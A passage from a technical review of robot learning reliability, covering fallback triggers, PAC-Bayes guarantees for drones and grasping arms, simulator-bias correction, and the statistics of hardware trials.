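Whether that is good enough depends on the fallback. Suppose a policy fails in 20 per cent of runs and the fallback fails in 10 per cent of the runs it takes over. If the trigger catches 80 per cent of failures in time and also interrupts 10 per cent of successful runs, the combined failure rate is 6.4 per cent, which is better than either system alone. Of all runs, 4 per cent are failures the trigger misses, 1.6 per cent are failures it catches but the fallback doesn't prevent, and 0.8 per cent would have succeeded without the interruption. With SmolVLA's trigger rates,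 the combined failure rate is about 16 per cent, so it would be better to use the fallback all the time.

The fallback can also be a person. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, argue that disagreement between actions is a poor reason to ask for help, since a robot can pick up a cup in several ways. Their system instead predicts the outcomes of several actions, and a vision-language model estimates the probability that each outcome is right and the probability that none is. The system uses past tasks to choose a cut-off that would have kept the right answers in, say, 90 per cent of cases. If one action remains above the cut-off, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks the person what they meant, and if only "none" remains, it asks them to take over.

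Yuan and colleagues report that this required less human intervention than earlier methods, both in simulation and on a physical robot. The 90 per cent guarantee applies only if new tasks resemble those used to set the cut-off. Asking also assumes that the person can help. *REALM* (2025), which uses a policy's uncertainty to choose between kinds of assistance, explicitly assumes that the person knows what to do and can generally give the right input when asked.

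### Agreement on a wrong action

Methods that rely on an ensemble can fail when its members make the same mistake, as the five heads in Li and colleagues' walking model tended to do. Rana and colleagues saw a similar effect early in training, when all ten policies gave actions close to zero. The ensemble's variance was low because the networks had learned almost nothing. The members soon diverged, but until then the controller had less influence than it should have.

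One way to make false agreement less likely in unfamiliar states is to add the output of a different fixed, untrained network to each ensemble member. The members then disagree at the start, and training removes the disagreement only where there is data. This method cannot detect a hazard that leaves the sensor readings unchanged.

Kahn and colleagues warn that an optimistic uncertainty estimate can lead to catastrophic failures, while a pessimistic one leaves the robot "perpetually scared". Pessimism is easier to notice because the robot keeps slowing down or handing over control, whereas an overconfident ensemble may give no sign of trouble until the robot fails.

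### Choosing the fallback

A poor controller can still help a policy learn. Rana and colleagues tried one that headed straight for the goal and ignored obstacles, and BCF learned a much better policy from it in simulation. But such a controller would be a dangerous fallback, because the robot would be more likely to hit an obstacle as the policy became less certain.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) points out that stopping can be unsafe for a balancing robot or one holding a hot object. Such a robot may first need to steady itself or put the object down.

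*Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026) compares fallbacks under the same trigger, which uses distance rules instead of an ensemble, and shows that the choice of fallback can greatly change the results. Holding still lowered task success by 28 to 30 percentage points compared with retreating, without measurably reducing hazards. Two methods that changed the policy's command as little as possible raised the hazard rate by 9 to 33 percentage points compared with retreating, without significantly improving success.

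*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) proposes a sequence of fallbacks. The robot first tries to stop safely, then to back up to an earlier state, then to find a new plan, and finally asks a person to operate it remotely. The paper argues that researchers should report how often a robot uses each fallback alongside its collision rate.

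## Guarantees from a probability distribution over policies

Before deploying a policy, engineers would like to know how often it will fail in places it has never seen. PAC-Bayes ("probably approximately correct" Bayes) theory can put an upper limit on the average failure rate. This limit requires the new places to come from the same distribution as the training ones, but unlike SafeOpt's guarantee, it doesn't depend on how smoothly performance changes between settings.

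Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, adapted the theory to robots. They define an environment as everything outside the robot that affects the task, such as a field of obstacles or an object to grasp. The robot's designers sample N training environments independently from a distribution they don't have to know. Each attempt is assigned a cost between 0 and 1, for instance 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. The designers need a way to measure this cost, usually a simulator.

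### The bound

Before looking at the N environments, the designers fix a prior, which here is a probability distribution over policies. Training then produces a second distribution, called the posterior. In each new environment, the robot draws one policy at random from the posterior and follows it. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training environments,

expected cost in a new environment ≤ training cost + √[(KL + ln(2√N/δ)) / (2N)]

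The training cost is the average cost of the posterior's policies in the N environments. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the posterior P has moved from the prior P₀:

KL = Σ P(π) ln[P(π)/P₀(π)]

where the sum runs over all policies π.

Suppose N = 1,000, KL = 10, δ = 0.01 and the training cost is 0.08. The logarithm is 8.75, so the square root is √(18.75/2,000) = 0.097 and the bound is 0.177. If the cost is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, the robot crashed in 8 per cent of training runs, and the designers can promise an average crash rate of at most 17.7 per cent in new environments.

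The KL term accounts for the designers' search for a good policy, which can exploit a limited set of environments just as it can exploit a learned model. For one policy chosen in advance, the chance that its training cost is too low by at least ε is at most exp(−2Nε²). With M candidates, the chance that this happens to at least one of them is at most M times as large. Setting that figure equal to δ gives

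ε = √[(ln M + ln(1/δ)) / (2N)]

If the prior spreads its probability evenly over M policies and the posterior picks just one, KL is exactly ln M. A KL of 10 is therefore like choosing one policy from about 22,000. The additional 2√N is needed for the bound to hold for every possible posterior at once.

The square-root formula is convenient for training but loose when the cost is low. For the final guarantee, Majumdar and colleagues use a tighter version, which finds the largest true cost q that satisfies

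c ln(c/q) + (1 − c) ln[(1 − c)/(1 − q)] ≤ (KL + ln(2√N/δ)) / N

where c is the training cost. In the example, this lowers the bound from 0.177 to 0.143.

Training on more environments can tighten the guarantee without improving the robot's performance. Majumdar and colleagues showed this with a simulated vehicle that chose among 50 steering rules. The guaranteed upper limit on its collision rate fell from 17.8 per cent with 100 environments to 9.6 per cent with 10,000. The actual rate, which they estimated from 100,000 new environments, stayed between 8.3 and 8.8 per cent.

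### A posterior without Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule determines the posterior from the prior and the data, and a misleading prior can make its conclusions wrong. In PAC-Bayes, the designers can choose any distribution as the posterior, and the bound holds for any prior they fixed without using the N environments. A poor prior leads to a large KL divergence, which weakens the guarantee, but the bound still holds.

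Training usually looks for the posterior with the lowest bound. With a finite set of policies, this posterior resembles the result of Bayes' rule:

weight of a policy ∝ prior weight × exp(−λ × its training cost)

But the exponential is not the probability of any observation, and λ is 4N times the square-root term in the bound. In the example, that term is 0.097, so λ is about 390. If two policies had equal prior weight, the one with a training cost 0.01 higher would get about a fiftieth of the other's weight.

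The probability 1 − δ also differs in meaning from a Bayesian probability. If the designers repeated the whole procedure with fresh training environments, the bound would fail in at most 1 per cent of the repetitions. This does not imply a 99 per cent chance, given the data, that this particular robot meets its bound.

Penalising KL can also improve the policy. In a simulated grasping task, Majumdar and colleagues' policy succeeded with 82 per cent of 1,000 new objects, while a network they trained without the penalty succeeded with 78 per cent. This is a modest gain from a single comparison. *PAC-DP* (2026) adds a similar penalty when training diffusion policies, which learn from demonstrations and produce actions by gradually removing random noise.

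For a large neural network, KL can become too large for the bound to be useful. Suppose the prior gives each weight a Gaussian distribution, and training shifts every mean by one standard deviation and halves every standard deviation. Each weight then adds 0.82 to KL, so KL is 8.2 for ten weights and about 82,000 for 100,000 weights. With 100,000 weights and 1,000 environments, the bound would be above 6, even though the cost cannot exceed 1.

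*Generalization Guarantees for Imitation Learning* (Ren, Veer and Majumdar, 2020) avoided this by putting the distribution over a few numbers instead of all the weights. People first demonstrated a task in a simulator, and a network learned to imitate them. A short list of numbers, ten for grasping and five for pushing boxes, selected how the network did the task, such as where on the rim to grasp a mug. The researchers then froze the network and used new simulated environments to shift the distribution towards lists that worked well. This raised the success rate on new simulated mugs from 83.3 to 98.4 per cent.

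### Drones, mugs and boxes

Majumdar and colleagues ran their hardware test on the Parrot Swing, a 75-gram drone. They trained a distribution over 100 steering rules in 1,000 simulated environments. The physical drone had to fly for five seconds at 2 metres per second without hitting large cylinders or the surrounding net, and land safely. The drone has no sensors for detecting obstacles, so a motion-capture system located them and software computed the distances that a depth sensor would have measured. The test therefore covers errors in the model of the drone's flight, but not those of a real depth sensor.

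Ren and colleagues tested their policies on a physical Franka Panda arm with a real depth camera, without further training. They repeated each test three times with the same 25 mugs or 15 blocks in different starting positions.

In *Probably Approximately Correct Vision-Based Planning using Motion Primitives*, Veer and Majumdar (2020) trained a simulated drone that uses depth images and a simulated four-legged Minitaur robot that crosses slopes of up to 35 degrees. They used one set of environments to train the prior and another to compute the bound. They left hardware tests for future work.

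The table gives the guarantee at 99 per cent confidence, the result in new simulated environments and the result on the physical robot.

| Task | Guaranteed at least | Simulation | Physical robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| drone avoiding cylinders | 88.6% | not reported | 18 of 20 |
| grasping mugs | 93.0% | 98.4% | 25, 25 and 24 of 25 |
| pushing boxes, easy | 88.8% | 93.7% | 12, 13 and 14 of 15 |
| pushing boxes, hard | 79.1% | 86.4% | 12, 12 and 12 of 15 |
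| drone using depth images | 78.5% | 81.6% | not tested |
| Minitaur on slopes | 79.3% | 82.2% | not tested |

In simulation, every result exceeded its guarantee by 3 to 7 percentage points. On hardware, the easy pushing task fell slightly short of its 88.8 per cent guarantee, with 39 successes in 45 attempts, or 86.7 per cent. Ren and colleagues suspect imperfect depth images and small differences in dynamics. The shortfall could also be chance, since a robot with a true success rate of exactly 88.8 per cent would succeed 39 times or fewer in about 39 per cent of such trials. The two figures may also measure slightly different things, because the guarantee for pushing covers a graded cost based on how far the box stops from the target, while the hardware rates appear to count complete successes.

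The drone's 18 successes in 20 flights are similarly weak evidence that the guarantee holds on hardware. A drone that succeeds only 75 per cent of the time would succeed at least 18 times in about 9 per cent of such tests.

### Predicting failures

The same theory can provide a guarantee for the trigger that activates a fallback. In *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022) trained a second network to predict from camera images when existing policies were about to fail. The predictor makes an error if it gives no warning before a failure or any warning during a successful run. Each run counts as one data point, so the images within a run need not be independent.

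They tested predictors on the Parrot Swing, again with computed depth images, and on a Franka Panda arm that grasped mugs using a real camera. The drone flew among randomly scattered obstacles, and then on courses with extra obstacles hidden behind others. These are the error rates:

| Task | Guaranteed at most | Simulation | Physical robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| drone, scattered obstacles | 12.8% | 10.1% | 1 of 15 |
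| drone, hidden obstacles | 15.4% | 12.5% | 2 of 15 |
| grasping, medium policy | 13.0% | 10.1% | 4 of 30 |
| grasping, weak policy | 14.2% | 11.8% | 4 of 30 |

For the best of three grasping policies, the predictor made 2 errors in 30 attempts (6.7 per cent), below the guaranteed limit of 8.7 per cent. For the medium policy, its error rate was 13.3 per cent, just above the limit, and one fewer error would have put it below.

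The drone test also shows how many crashes the predictor prevented. Whenever it stopped a flight, the researchers flew the course again without it. By this measure, the drone would have crashed in 11 of 30 flights. The predictor stopped all 11 in time, but also stopped 3 of the 19 flights that would have succeeded, so 14 flights did not finish the course. This is good evidence that the predictor reduces crashes on a physical robot, although a repeated flight may differ slightly from the original.

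A failure predictor can have a low total error rate and still miss many of the failures. Farid and colleagues give an example in which failures make up 12.5 per cent of cases and the available observations never make a failure more likely than a success. The predictor with the lowest total error then never gives a warning, so it is right in 87.5 per cent of cases but misses every failure. They therefore derived separate bounds on the share of failures the predictor misses and the share of successes it interrupts.

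Those bounds require enough examples of the rarer outcome. A policy that succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time fails in only about ten of 10,000 training environments. Farid and colleagues acknowledge that their approach, like statistical approaches in general, has difficulty giving meaningful guarantees for policies this good.

They also compare their method with conformal prediction, which needs less data. Conformal prediction's usual guarantee holds on average over possible training sets, so a predictor built from one unrepresentative training set may exceed the stated error rate. PAC-Bayes limits the probability of this to δ.

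### What the average leaves out

The PAC-Bayes bound covers a cost averaged over environments and the policies in the posterior. A bound of 0.177 would still hold if the robot crashed every time in one home out of ten, perhaps those with glass doors, or if the posterior gave 5 per cent of its weight to a policy that always crashes. Majumdar and colleagues note that a single fixed policy may be preferable where safety is critical, and suggest extending their method to such policies.

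This bound also does not constrain CVaR at level 0.1. If up to 17.7 per cent of runs may end in a crash, the worst tenth could all be crashes.

When the cost is graded, the bound may not limit the crash rate. Veer and Majumdar assign a cost of 1 − t/T to a drone that crashes after t seconds of a course lasting T seconds. This cost measures how much of each course the drone completes, but they describe their result as a guarantee that the drone will, on average, get through 78 per cent of new obstacle courses. A drone that crashed nine-tenths of the way through every course would have an average cost of only 0.1, well within the bound.

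Guaranteeing a very low failure rate takes many environments, even if the policy never fails in training. With KL = 10 and δ = 0.01, the tighter version of the bound requires about 1,900 environments without a failure to guarantee a rate below 1 per cent, and about 20,000 for 0.1 per cent. A simulator can supply that many, but its errors then matter more than the sample size, because a small mistake in the simulated physics could change a failure rate of 0.1 per cent by a large factor.

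### Environments from a different source

Majumdar and colleagues extended the bound to new environments from a different distribution, provided that its KL divergence from the training distribution is below a limit set by the designers. They tested this with a simulated vehicle and obstacles whose average radius was 11 cm larger than in training. With 5,000 training environments, they could guarantee a success rate of 80.3 per cent for every distribution within the limit. The vehicle succeeded about 91.8 per cent of the time in the environments with larger obstacles.

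The guarantee is low because it has to cover the worst distribution within the limit. By the researchers' formula, even unlimited data would raise it to only about 83 per cent. The designers also have to know the limit. In this test, the researchers could calculate the divergence because they had chosen both distributions of obstacle sizes, but nobody has formulas for the distributions in the homes or factories where a robot will work.

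Like CVaR, this extension cannot cover an event that has zero probability in training, because any distribution that gives that event positive probability has an infinite KL divergence from the training distribution.

### From the simulator to the physical robot

A bound computed in a simulator applies to simulated costs. If the simulated gripper holds objects more firmly than the real one, the training cost underestimates the physical robot's cost, and adding more simulated objects will not correct this.

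Majumdar and colleagues point out that designers can instead measure the training costs on the physical robot, at least for tasks such as grasping, where a failure does little harm. The bound would then apply directly to that robot, but hardware trials are expensive. Reducing the number of environments from 1,000 to 100, with the other figures unchanged, raises the result of the square-root formula from 0.177 to 0.377. Designers would also need to try several policies from the posterior in each environment to estimate the training cost.

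Two recent papers use a small number of physical trials to correct a large number of simulated ones. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) presents SureSim, which gives confidence intervals for a manipulation policy's real performance. The researchers choose n environments at random and run the policy in each of them both physically and in simulation. They run it only in simulation in N others. The estimate is

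average simulated score in the N environments + average of (real score − simulated score) in the n pairs

The second term corrects the simulator's bias. This approach, called prediction-powered inference, originally combined measured data with the predictions of machine-learning models.

Suppose a policy succeeds in 90 per cent of 1,000 simulated runs. In 50 paired trials, it succeeds 45 times in simulation and 40 times on the robot, and it succeeds in simulation whenever it succeeds on the robot. The average difference is −0.1, so the estimated real success rate is 0.9 − 0.1 = 80 per cent. The 50 physical trials alone would give the same estimate, but with a standard error of 5.7 percentage points instead of 4.3. Reaching 4.3 points without the simulator would take about 85 physical trials.

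The gain depends on whether the simulator fails in the same environments as the robot. If its successes and failures were unrelated to the real ones, the standard error in this example would rise to 7.1 points, and the researchers would do better to ignore the simulator. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses the same kind of estimator with scores between 0 and 1. To match simulated runs to real ones, it rebuilds scenes with 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a cloud of small, soft-edged blobs.

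These methods measure the simulator's bias, whereas the PAC-Bayes extension assumes a limit on it. They only evaluate finished policies, so designers could use PAC-Bayes to train a policy in simulation and then estimate its real performance from paired trials. But the estimate is still an average, and the physical trials must use a random sample of the environments where the robot will work.

Rare failures that the simulator leaves out remain difficult to detect. If such a failure occurs in 1 per cent of real runs, 50 pairs have a 60 per cent chance of missing it. If real and simulated scores agree in every pair, the correction and the observed spread of the differences are both zero, and an interval based on that spread would be much too narrow. A valid interval must allow for disagreements that have not yet occurred, and only more physical trials can reduce that allowance.

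## What the physical trials show when set side by side

We can compare how well each trial in the earlier sections supports the claim that using probabilities made the robot more reliable. We cannot rank the success rates, such as 88 per cent for grasping and 70 per cent for climbing a ramp, because the robots did different jobs. The last column of the table shows whether the researchers changed only the probabilistic part between tests on the physical robot.

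| Case | What is uncertain | How the method uses it | Hardware trials | Baseline | Outcome measured | Probabilistic part isolated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasping arms, Bodnar and colleagues | return | reweights quantiles to choose actions | 210 per policy | QT-Opt; risk-neutral version | grasps, broken fingers | caution yes, critic no |
| ANYmal on steps, Schneider and colleagues | return | reweights quantiles in training | 45 | other risk settings | refusals, failures, successes | caution yes, critic no |
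| Aliengo, Shi and colleagues | return | CVaR in training | not reported | none | recovery from pushes and loads | no |
| Go2 on ramp and turf, Zeng and Dixit | return | keeps CVaR above a threshold in training | 15 per policy and surface (stated) | PPO | success | partly |
| Go2 on hind legs, Zhang, Corcodel and Zhao | return | spread sets optimism in training | not reported | none | demonstration | no |
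| ANYmal on step and stairs, Ovinnikov and colleagues | safety cost | chooses training conditions | 300 step crossings per method | two other training schedules | shank collisions | only in simulation |
| Loon balloons, Bellemare, Candido and colleagues | wind; return | wind estimate as input; mean return to choose actions | almost 3,000 flight hours | hand-designed controller | time in range | no |
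| Laundry, boxes and espresso, Amin and colleagues | return | mean return labels actions | 600 to 960 practice attempts per round on two tasks | model before practice | success, throughput | no |
| ANYmal D and G1, Li and colleagues | dynamics | disagreement lowers the reward in training | not reported | PPO from a simulator | walking performance | only in simulation |
| Damaged six-legged robot, Cully and colleagues | speed of each gait | chooses the next gait to try | 240 searches | hand-designed gait | speed after damage | only in simulation |
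| Drone tuning, Berkenkamp and colleagues | performance of each setting | excludes settings that may be unsafe | 30 settings | none flown | drops below the safety limit | no |
| Franka arm, Rana and colleagues | policy's action | sets the policy's influence | probably 56 goals per method | policy alone; controller alone | goals reached | no |
| Drone and small car near obstacles, Kahn and colleagues | collision | slows the robot | drone: 5 training runs with, 5 without; car: 2 per setting | same method without the term | collisions during and after training | yes |
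| Drone, mugs and boxes, Majumdar and colleagues, Ren and colleagues | cost in new places | bounds the average cost | 20 flights, 75 grasps, 90 pushes | none | crashes, successes | no |
| Failure predictor, Farid and colleagues | whether a run will fail | stops the robot | 30 flights, 90 grasps | stopped flights repeated without it | crashes, false alarms | warning yes, bound no |

In most rows, nobody ran the physical robot with only the probabilistic part removed, so the robot might have done just as well without it.

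Farid and colleagues came closest to a clean test of whether a robot fails less often. Their predictor stopped 14 of 30 drone flights, including all 11 that would have crashed. Stopping 14 flights at random would have had about a 7 in a million chance of catching all 11.

Kahn and colleagues also ran one method with and without its uncertainty term. The term reduced high-speed collisions while their drone and small car were learning, but after training, the car avoided collisions about equally often with and without it.

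### What a given number of trials can show

If a robot's true failure rate is p, the chance that it completes n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about exp(−pn) for small p. This chance drops to 0.05 when pn is about 3, which gives the bound of 3/n used earlier.

To show that a robot fails in under 0.1 per cent of trials, the researchers would therefore need about 3,000 trials without a failure. With one failure they would need about 4,700 trials, and with two about 6,300. If a trial and its reset take five minutes, 3,000 trials take 250 hours. Yet a failure rate of 0.1 per cent is not especially low for a working robot, since a robot that does 100 tasks a day would fail every ten days on average.

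No policy in the table has close to 3,000 independent trials. In the stair test by Ovinnikov and colleagues, the new policy had no shank collisions in 50 trips, which only puts the collision rate below about 6 per cent.

Ordinary success rates need fewer trials. The margin of error at 95 per cent confidence is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is now the success rate. At 80 per cent success and 210 independent grasps, this is 5.4 percentage points either way. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, give a simpler rule for success rates between 25 and 75 per cent, which is that the margin is about 1/√n if n is at least 36. They also write that researchers can typically run only 10 to 60 trials per setting. Even 60 trials leave a margin of 13 points.

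The 210 grasps were not fully independent, because seven robots made 30 each. One arm may have a worse camera position or a worn gripper, which would affect all 30 of its grasps. If outcomes on the same robot have a correlation of 0.05, the variance increases by a factor of 1 + 29 × 0.05 = 2.45 and the margin widens to 8.5 points. This would affect a comparison of two policies less if both ran on the same arms, because a poor arm would lower both success rates.

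All seven robots grasped similar sets of six objects, so more grasps would make the success rate for those objects more precise but provide little evidence about how well the robots would grasp other objects.

Comparing two policies takes more trials than measuring one. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 20 to 10 per cent, researchers need about 200 trials per policy. For a drop from 5 to 2.5 per cent, they need about 900. Improvements from a new method therefore become harder to demonstrate as robots become more reliable.

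### ANYmal's refusals

Fisher's exact test can compare two policies when there are few trials. It takes the total number of failures as given and computes how often chance alone would divide them at least as unevenly as in the experiment.

On the 41 cm step, ANYmal made a failed attempt in all seven trials with the neutral setting and in one of seven with the cautious setting. If the setting made no difference, the eight failures would be spread at random over the 14 trials, which can happen in 3,003 ways. In seven of these, all the neutral trials and one cautious trial fail, and in another seven the reverse happens. The probability of a division this uneven is therefore 14/3,003, or about 0.005.

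The same calculation for the 27 cm step gives about 0.6, because failed attempts fell only from six of eight to four of eight. But both results depend on how we count refusals:

| What counts as a bad outcome | 41 cm: cautious | 41 cm: neutral | p | 27 cm: cautious | 27 cm: neutral | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| failed attempt, out of all trials | 1 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 0.005 | 4 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 0.6 |
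| failed attempt, out of attempts | 1 of 1 | 7 of 7 | 1 | 4 of 6 | 6 of 7 | 0.6 |
| step not climbed | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 1 | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 1 |

In the first row, a refusal counts as a failure avoided. By that measure, the result on the high step is strong evidence that caution changed what the robot did. But a robot that never moved would have done even better, with no failed attempts in seven trials and a p of 0.0006. The difference disappears when a refusal counts as a task left undone, as in the last row.

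Counting only attempts can bias the comparison. If the cautious robot refuses to climb when it approaches the step at a bad angle, its remaining attempts are the easier ones. It could then have a lower failure rate per attempt without climbing any better. Researchers could check for this by recording the starting position of every trial, including those that end in a refusal.

A p of 0.6 on the lower step (27 cm) does not mean that the two settings are equally good there. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) illustrates a Bayesian alternative, which starts from a uniform prior on each policy's success rate and computes the probability that one policy's true rate is higher. Applied to failed attempts on this step, with refusals counted as failures avoided, the method gives a probability of about 83 per cent that the cautious setting has the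 lower failure rate. This favours the cautious setting, but eight trials per setting are too few to settle the matter.

All these figures come from one trained network under different settings, so they cannot show whether a second training run would produce a robot that refuses in the same places. In simulated tests of the Go2 on its hind legs, success under load varied so much between runs of the same method that one lucky or unlucky run could have reversed the ranking.

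### Other explanations for the improvements

Domain randomisation is one alternative explanation, and Schneider and colleagues credit it with the transfer of their policy to the physical ANYmal. It cannot explain why the cautious setting refused more often, because all the settings used a single network trained with the same randomisation. It could explain much of what the physical Aliengo did, since that robot's policy also trained under pushes and varied conditions, and its physical trials had no baseline for comparison. The simulated tests weaken this explanation somewhat, because PPO with a wider range of randomisation did much worse than the cautious policy on flat ground.

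Some robots also had more or better data than their baselines. Amin and colleagues compared a model that had practised a task with one that had not, and Li and colleagues gave their world models real recordings that the simulator-trained policy lacked. Bodnar and colleagues avoided this problem by training every policy for the physical test on the same recorded episodes.

In other cases, the reliability may come from a conventional safety system. Loon's balloons flew with a separate safety layer, and the robot arm tested by Rana and colleagues reached no more goals with the fused controller than with the hand-designed one alone.

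Tuning is a particular concern in the grasping trial, where the success rate of 87.6 per cent was the best of six risk settings. If all six had a true success rate of 82 per cent, the same as the neutral version, the best of them would still score about 85.4 per cent on average, with 210 independent grasps each. Picking the best setting could therefore account for more than half of the cautious version's 5.6-point gain over the neutral one.

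Fisher's test gives p of about 0.14 for the best cautious setting against the neutral version of the same critic, before correcting for having picked the best of six. Combining the three cautious settings, which succeeded in 539 of 630 attempts, avoids picking a winner and gives p of about 0.2 against the same neutral version. If we add the neutral policy with fixed quantiles to the neutral side, p drops to about 0.04. Since the conclusion depends on which neutral policies we include, researchers should choose the comparison before the trial.

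The 12-point gain from QT-Opt to the neutral distributional version is much harder to attribute to chance (p ≈ 0.006). But the critic was not the only change, so the test does not show which change helped. It also does not account for luck in training, because the paper gives one physical success rate per policy. Such luck had little effect in simulation, where the standard deviation across five training runs with the same settings was between 0.1 and 1.3 percentage points.

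### Results from simulation alone

Researchers can run far more trials in simulation than on physical robots, and can repeat them under nearly identical conditions. Groom, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran such trials in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Manipulation*, using a simulated Toyota robot with an arm on a wheeled base. They used distributional PPO with the Wang measure, the combination also used on ANYmal, to train a policy with exact information about its surroundings. They then trained a second policy to imitate the first using depth images, which a physical robot could also supply.

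The robot was tested on reaching a target among moving and fixed obstacles and on picking up a cube. Each setting had 800 episodes per task, spread over 32 environments. Overall, the risk-aware policies performed about as well as the risk-neutral ones.

The benefit of caution appeared in a separate test of 800 episodes, with the cube far back on the table, near the limit of the robot's reach. The cautious settings had a better average return over the worst 20 per cent of episodes. The risk-seeking settings had a higher average over all episodes, apparently because they grasped sooner and so held the cube at its goal for longer. These results are consistent with the method's design, but they come from a single difficult arrangement of the task, and the effect weakened at the most extreme settings.

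Groom and colleagues call testing on physical robots "a critical next step". They also acknowledge that their method treats all uncertainty as chance, because it takes the critic's return distribution as correct. The cautious policy could therefore fail as easily as the neutral one on a real table with an unfamiliar surface.

The experiment also provides some evidence about the critic, since neutral distributional PPO learned to pick up the cube and ordinary PPO did not. Both were trained with the same settings, chosen without an extensive search, so ordinary PPO might have succeeded with different ones.

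*RS-Diffuser* (Gong, 2026) uses a return distribution to steer a planner. The planner starts with random noise and gradually turns it into a sequence of future states. At each stage, a quantile critic predicts the return distribution of the unfinished plan, and the planner shifts the plan to raise its CVaR. The user can change the level of caution without retraining.

The tests cover simulated walkers and two navigation tasks in which the shortest route crosses a hazardous area. Each method ran for 100 test episodes on each of five random seeds. In the harder navigation task, a simulated four-legged robot spent an average of 269 time steps in hazardous areas, compared with 291.5 for the next-best method, UDAC. Its average return over the worst tenth of episodes was −574, compared with −599 for UDAC. With standard deviations of about 50 over five seeds, the standard error of that difference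 is about 33, so chance could easily explain it. The gain was much clearer on one dataset for a hopping robot, where the averages were 1,590 and 1,502, with standard deviations of 31 and 19.

Gong also varied only the level of caution in one trained planner, which few of the physical trials do. On a medium-quality dataset for a running robot, lowering the CVaR level from 0.2 to 0.05 raised the average of the worst episodes from 271 to 305 but, as expected, reduced the overall average from 452 to 408. The comparison does not include level 1, the ordinary mean, so we cannot tell how much the planner gains from caution overall. Gong leaves real-world robotics tasks to future work.

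These simulations make the methods more plausible, but policies have not always ranked the same on hardware as in simulation. The ranking roughly held for the grasping arms, but not for Zeng and Dixit's Go2 on a ramp.

### How to run a better hardware trial

The usual statistical tests assume that researchers fix the number of trials in advance. If they test the results after 20 trials, find no clear winner, add 20 more and test again, they are more likely to find a difference that is due to chance. If they test the data five times at equal intervals, each time using a 5 per cent threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is about 14 per cent.

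Snyder and colleagues developed a test called STEP that lets researchers check the results after every trial. They first choose a maximum number of trials and an acceptable total risk of a false positive. STEP divides this risk evenly over the trials, so a 5 per cent risk over 50 trials allows 0.1 percentage points for each. Before the trials begin, it computes which combinations of success counts are convincing enough to stop testing.

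In one hardware test, two policies folded a towel with success rates of 56 and 92 per cent over 50 trials each. STEP could have stopped after 19 trials per policy. In another, a robot put a carrot on a plate under two sets of conditions, with success rates of 59 and 68 per cent. After 100 trials in each, STEP still had not reached a decision. If those were the true rates, the test would have to allow up to about 500 trials per condition to decide reliably. The apparent gain from caution in the grasping trial was smaller than this nine-point difference.

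*Beyond Binary Success* extends the idea to scores between 0 and 1, which can give a robot credit for completing part of a task. The evidence starts at 1, and each pair of trials multiplies it by

1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀)

where r₁ and r₀ are the scores of the new and old policies. The weight ξ lies between 0 and 1 and can depend only on earlier pairs. Researchers stop when the evidence reaches 20. If the new policy is no better, the multiplier averages at most 1, so the evidence has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever getting that high. With ξ = 0.5, each pair in which only the new policy succeeds multiplies the evidence by 1.5, and eight such pairs in a row bring it to 25.6.

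In evaluations that included more than 4,500 hardware trials, this method needed up to 70 per cent fewer trials than standard fixed-size tests. Scoring partial progress often distinguishes two policies sooner than recording only success or failure, but it can also give a high score to a robot that rarely finishes the task. In one test by Kress-Gazit and colleagues, a policy flipped a pancake in all 23 trials but completed the whole task, which included serving it, in only 4.

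The nine grasping policies form 36 pairs, so a standard correction for multiple comparisons would lower the significance threshold for each pair from 0.05 to about 0.0014. *AnyRank* (2026) presents a more efficient way to rank several policies that also lets researchers stop testing early. According to the same paper, hardware trials are often too few for the large-sample approximations common in robotics research.

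Statistics cannot correct for a change in the laboratory. A shirt-folding policy tested by Kress-Gazit and colleagues succeeded in 13 of 20 trials from four starting arrangements. After someone reorganised the laboratory, it failed all eight trials from the same arrangements. By Fisher's test, a drop this large would have a probability of about 0.002 if the policy's chance of success had stayed the same. If the researchers had tested one policy before the reorganisation and another after it, they could have mistaken this effect for a difference between the policies.

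They therefore recommend alternating between policies in one session, with matched starting conditions and an evaluator who does not know which policy is running. Someone other than the evaluator should define success in detail beforehand. Neither the grasping paper nor the ANYmal paper mentions blind evaluation. Blinding would matter most for outcomes that require judgement, such as whether a robot that hesitates in front of a step has refused it or tried and failed.

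Kress-Gazit and colleagues also recommend publishing the number of trials, the starting conditions and a description of the failures. In their example, two policies had almost equal success rates at putting an energy bar on a tray, with 13 and 14 successes in 20 trials. When the first policy failed, it was mostly because it didn't grasp the bar or dropped it. The second picked the bar up every time but sometimes left it in the wrong place, so it would be much better for carrying glass.
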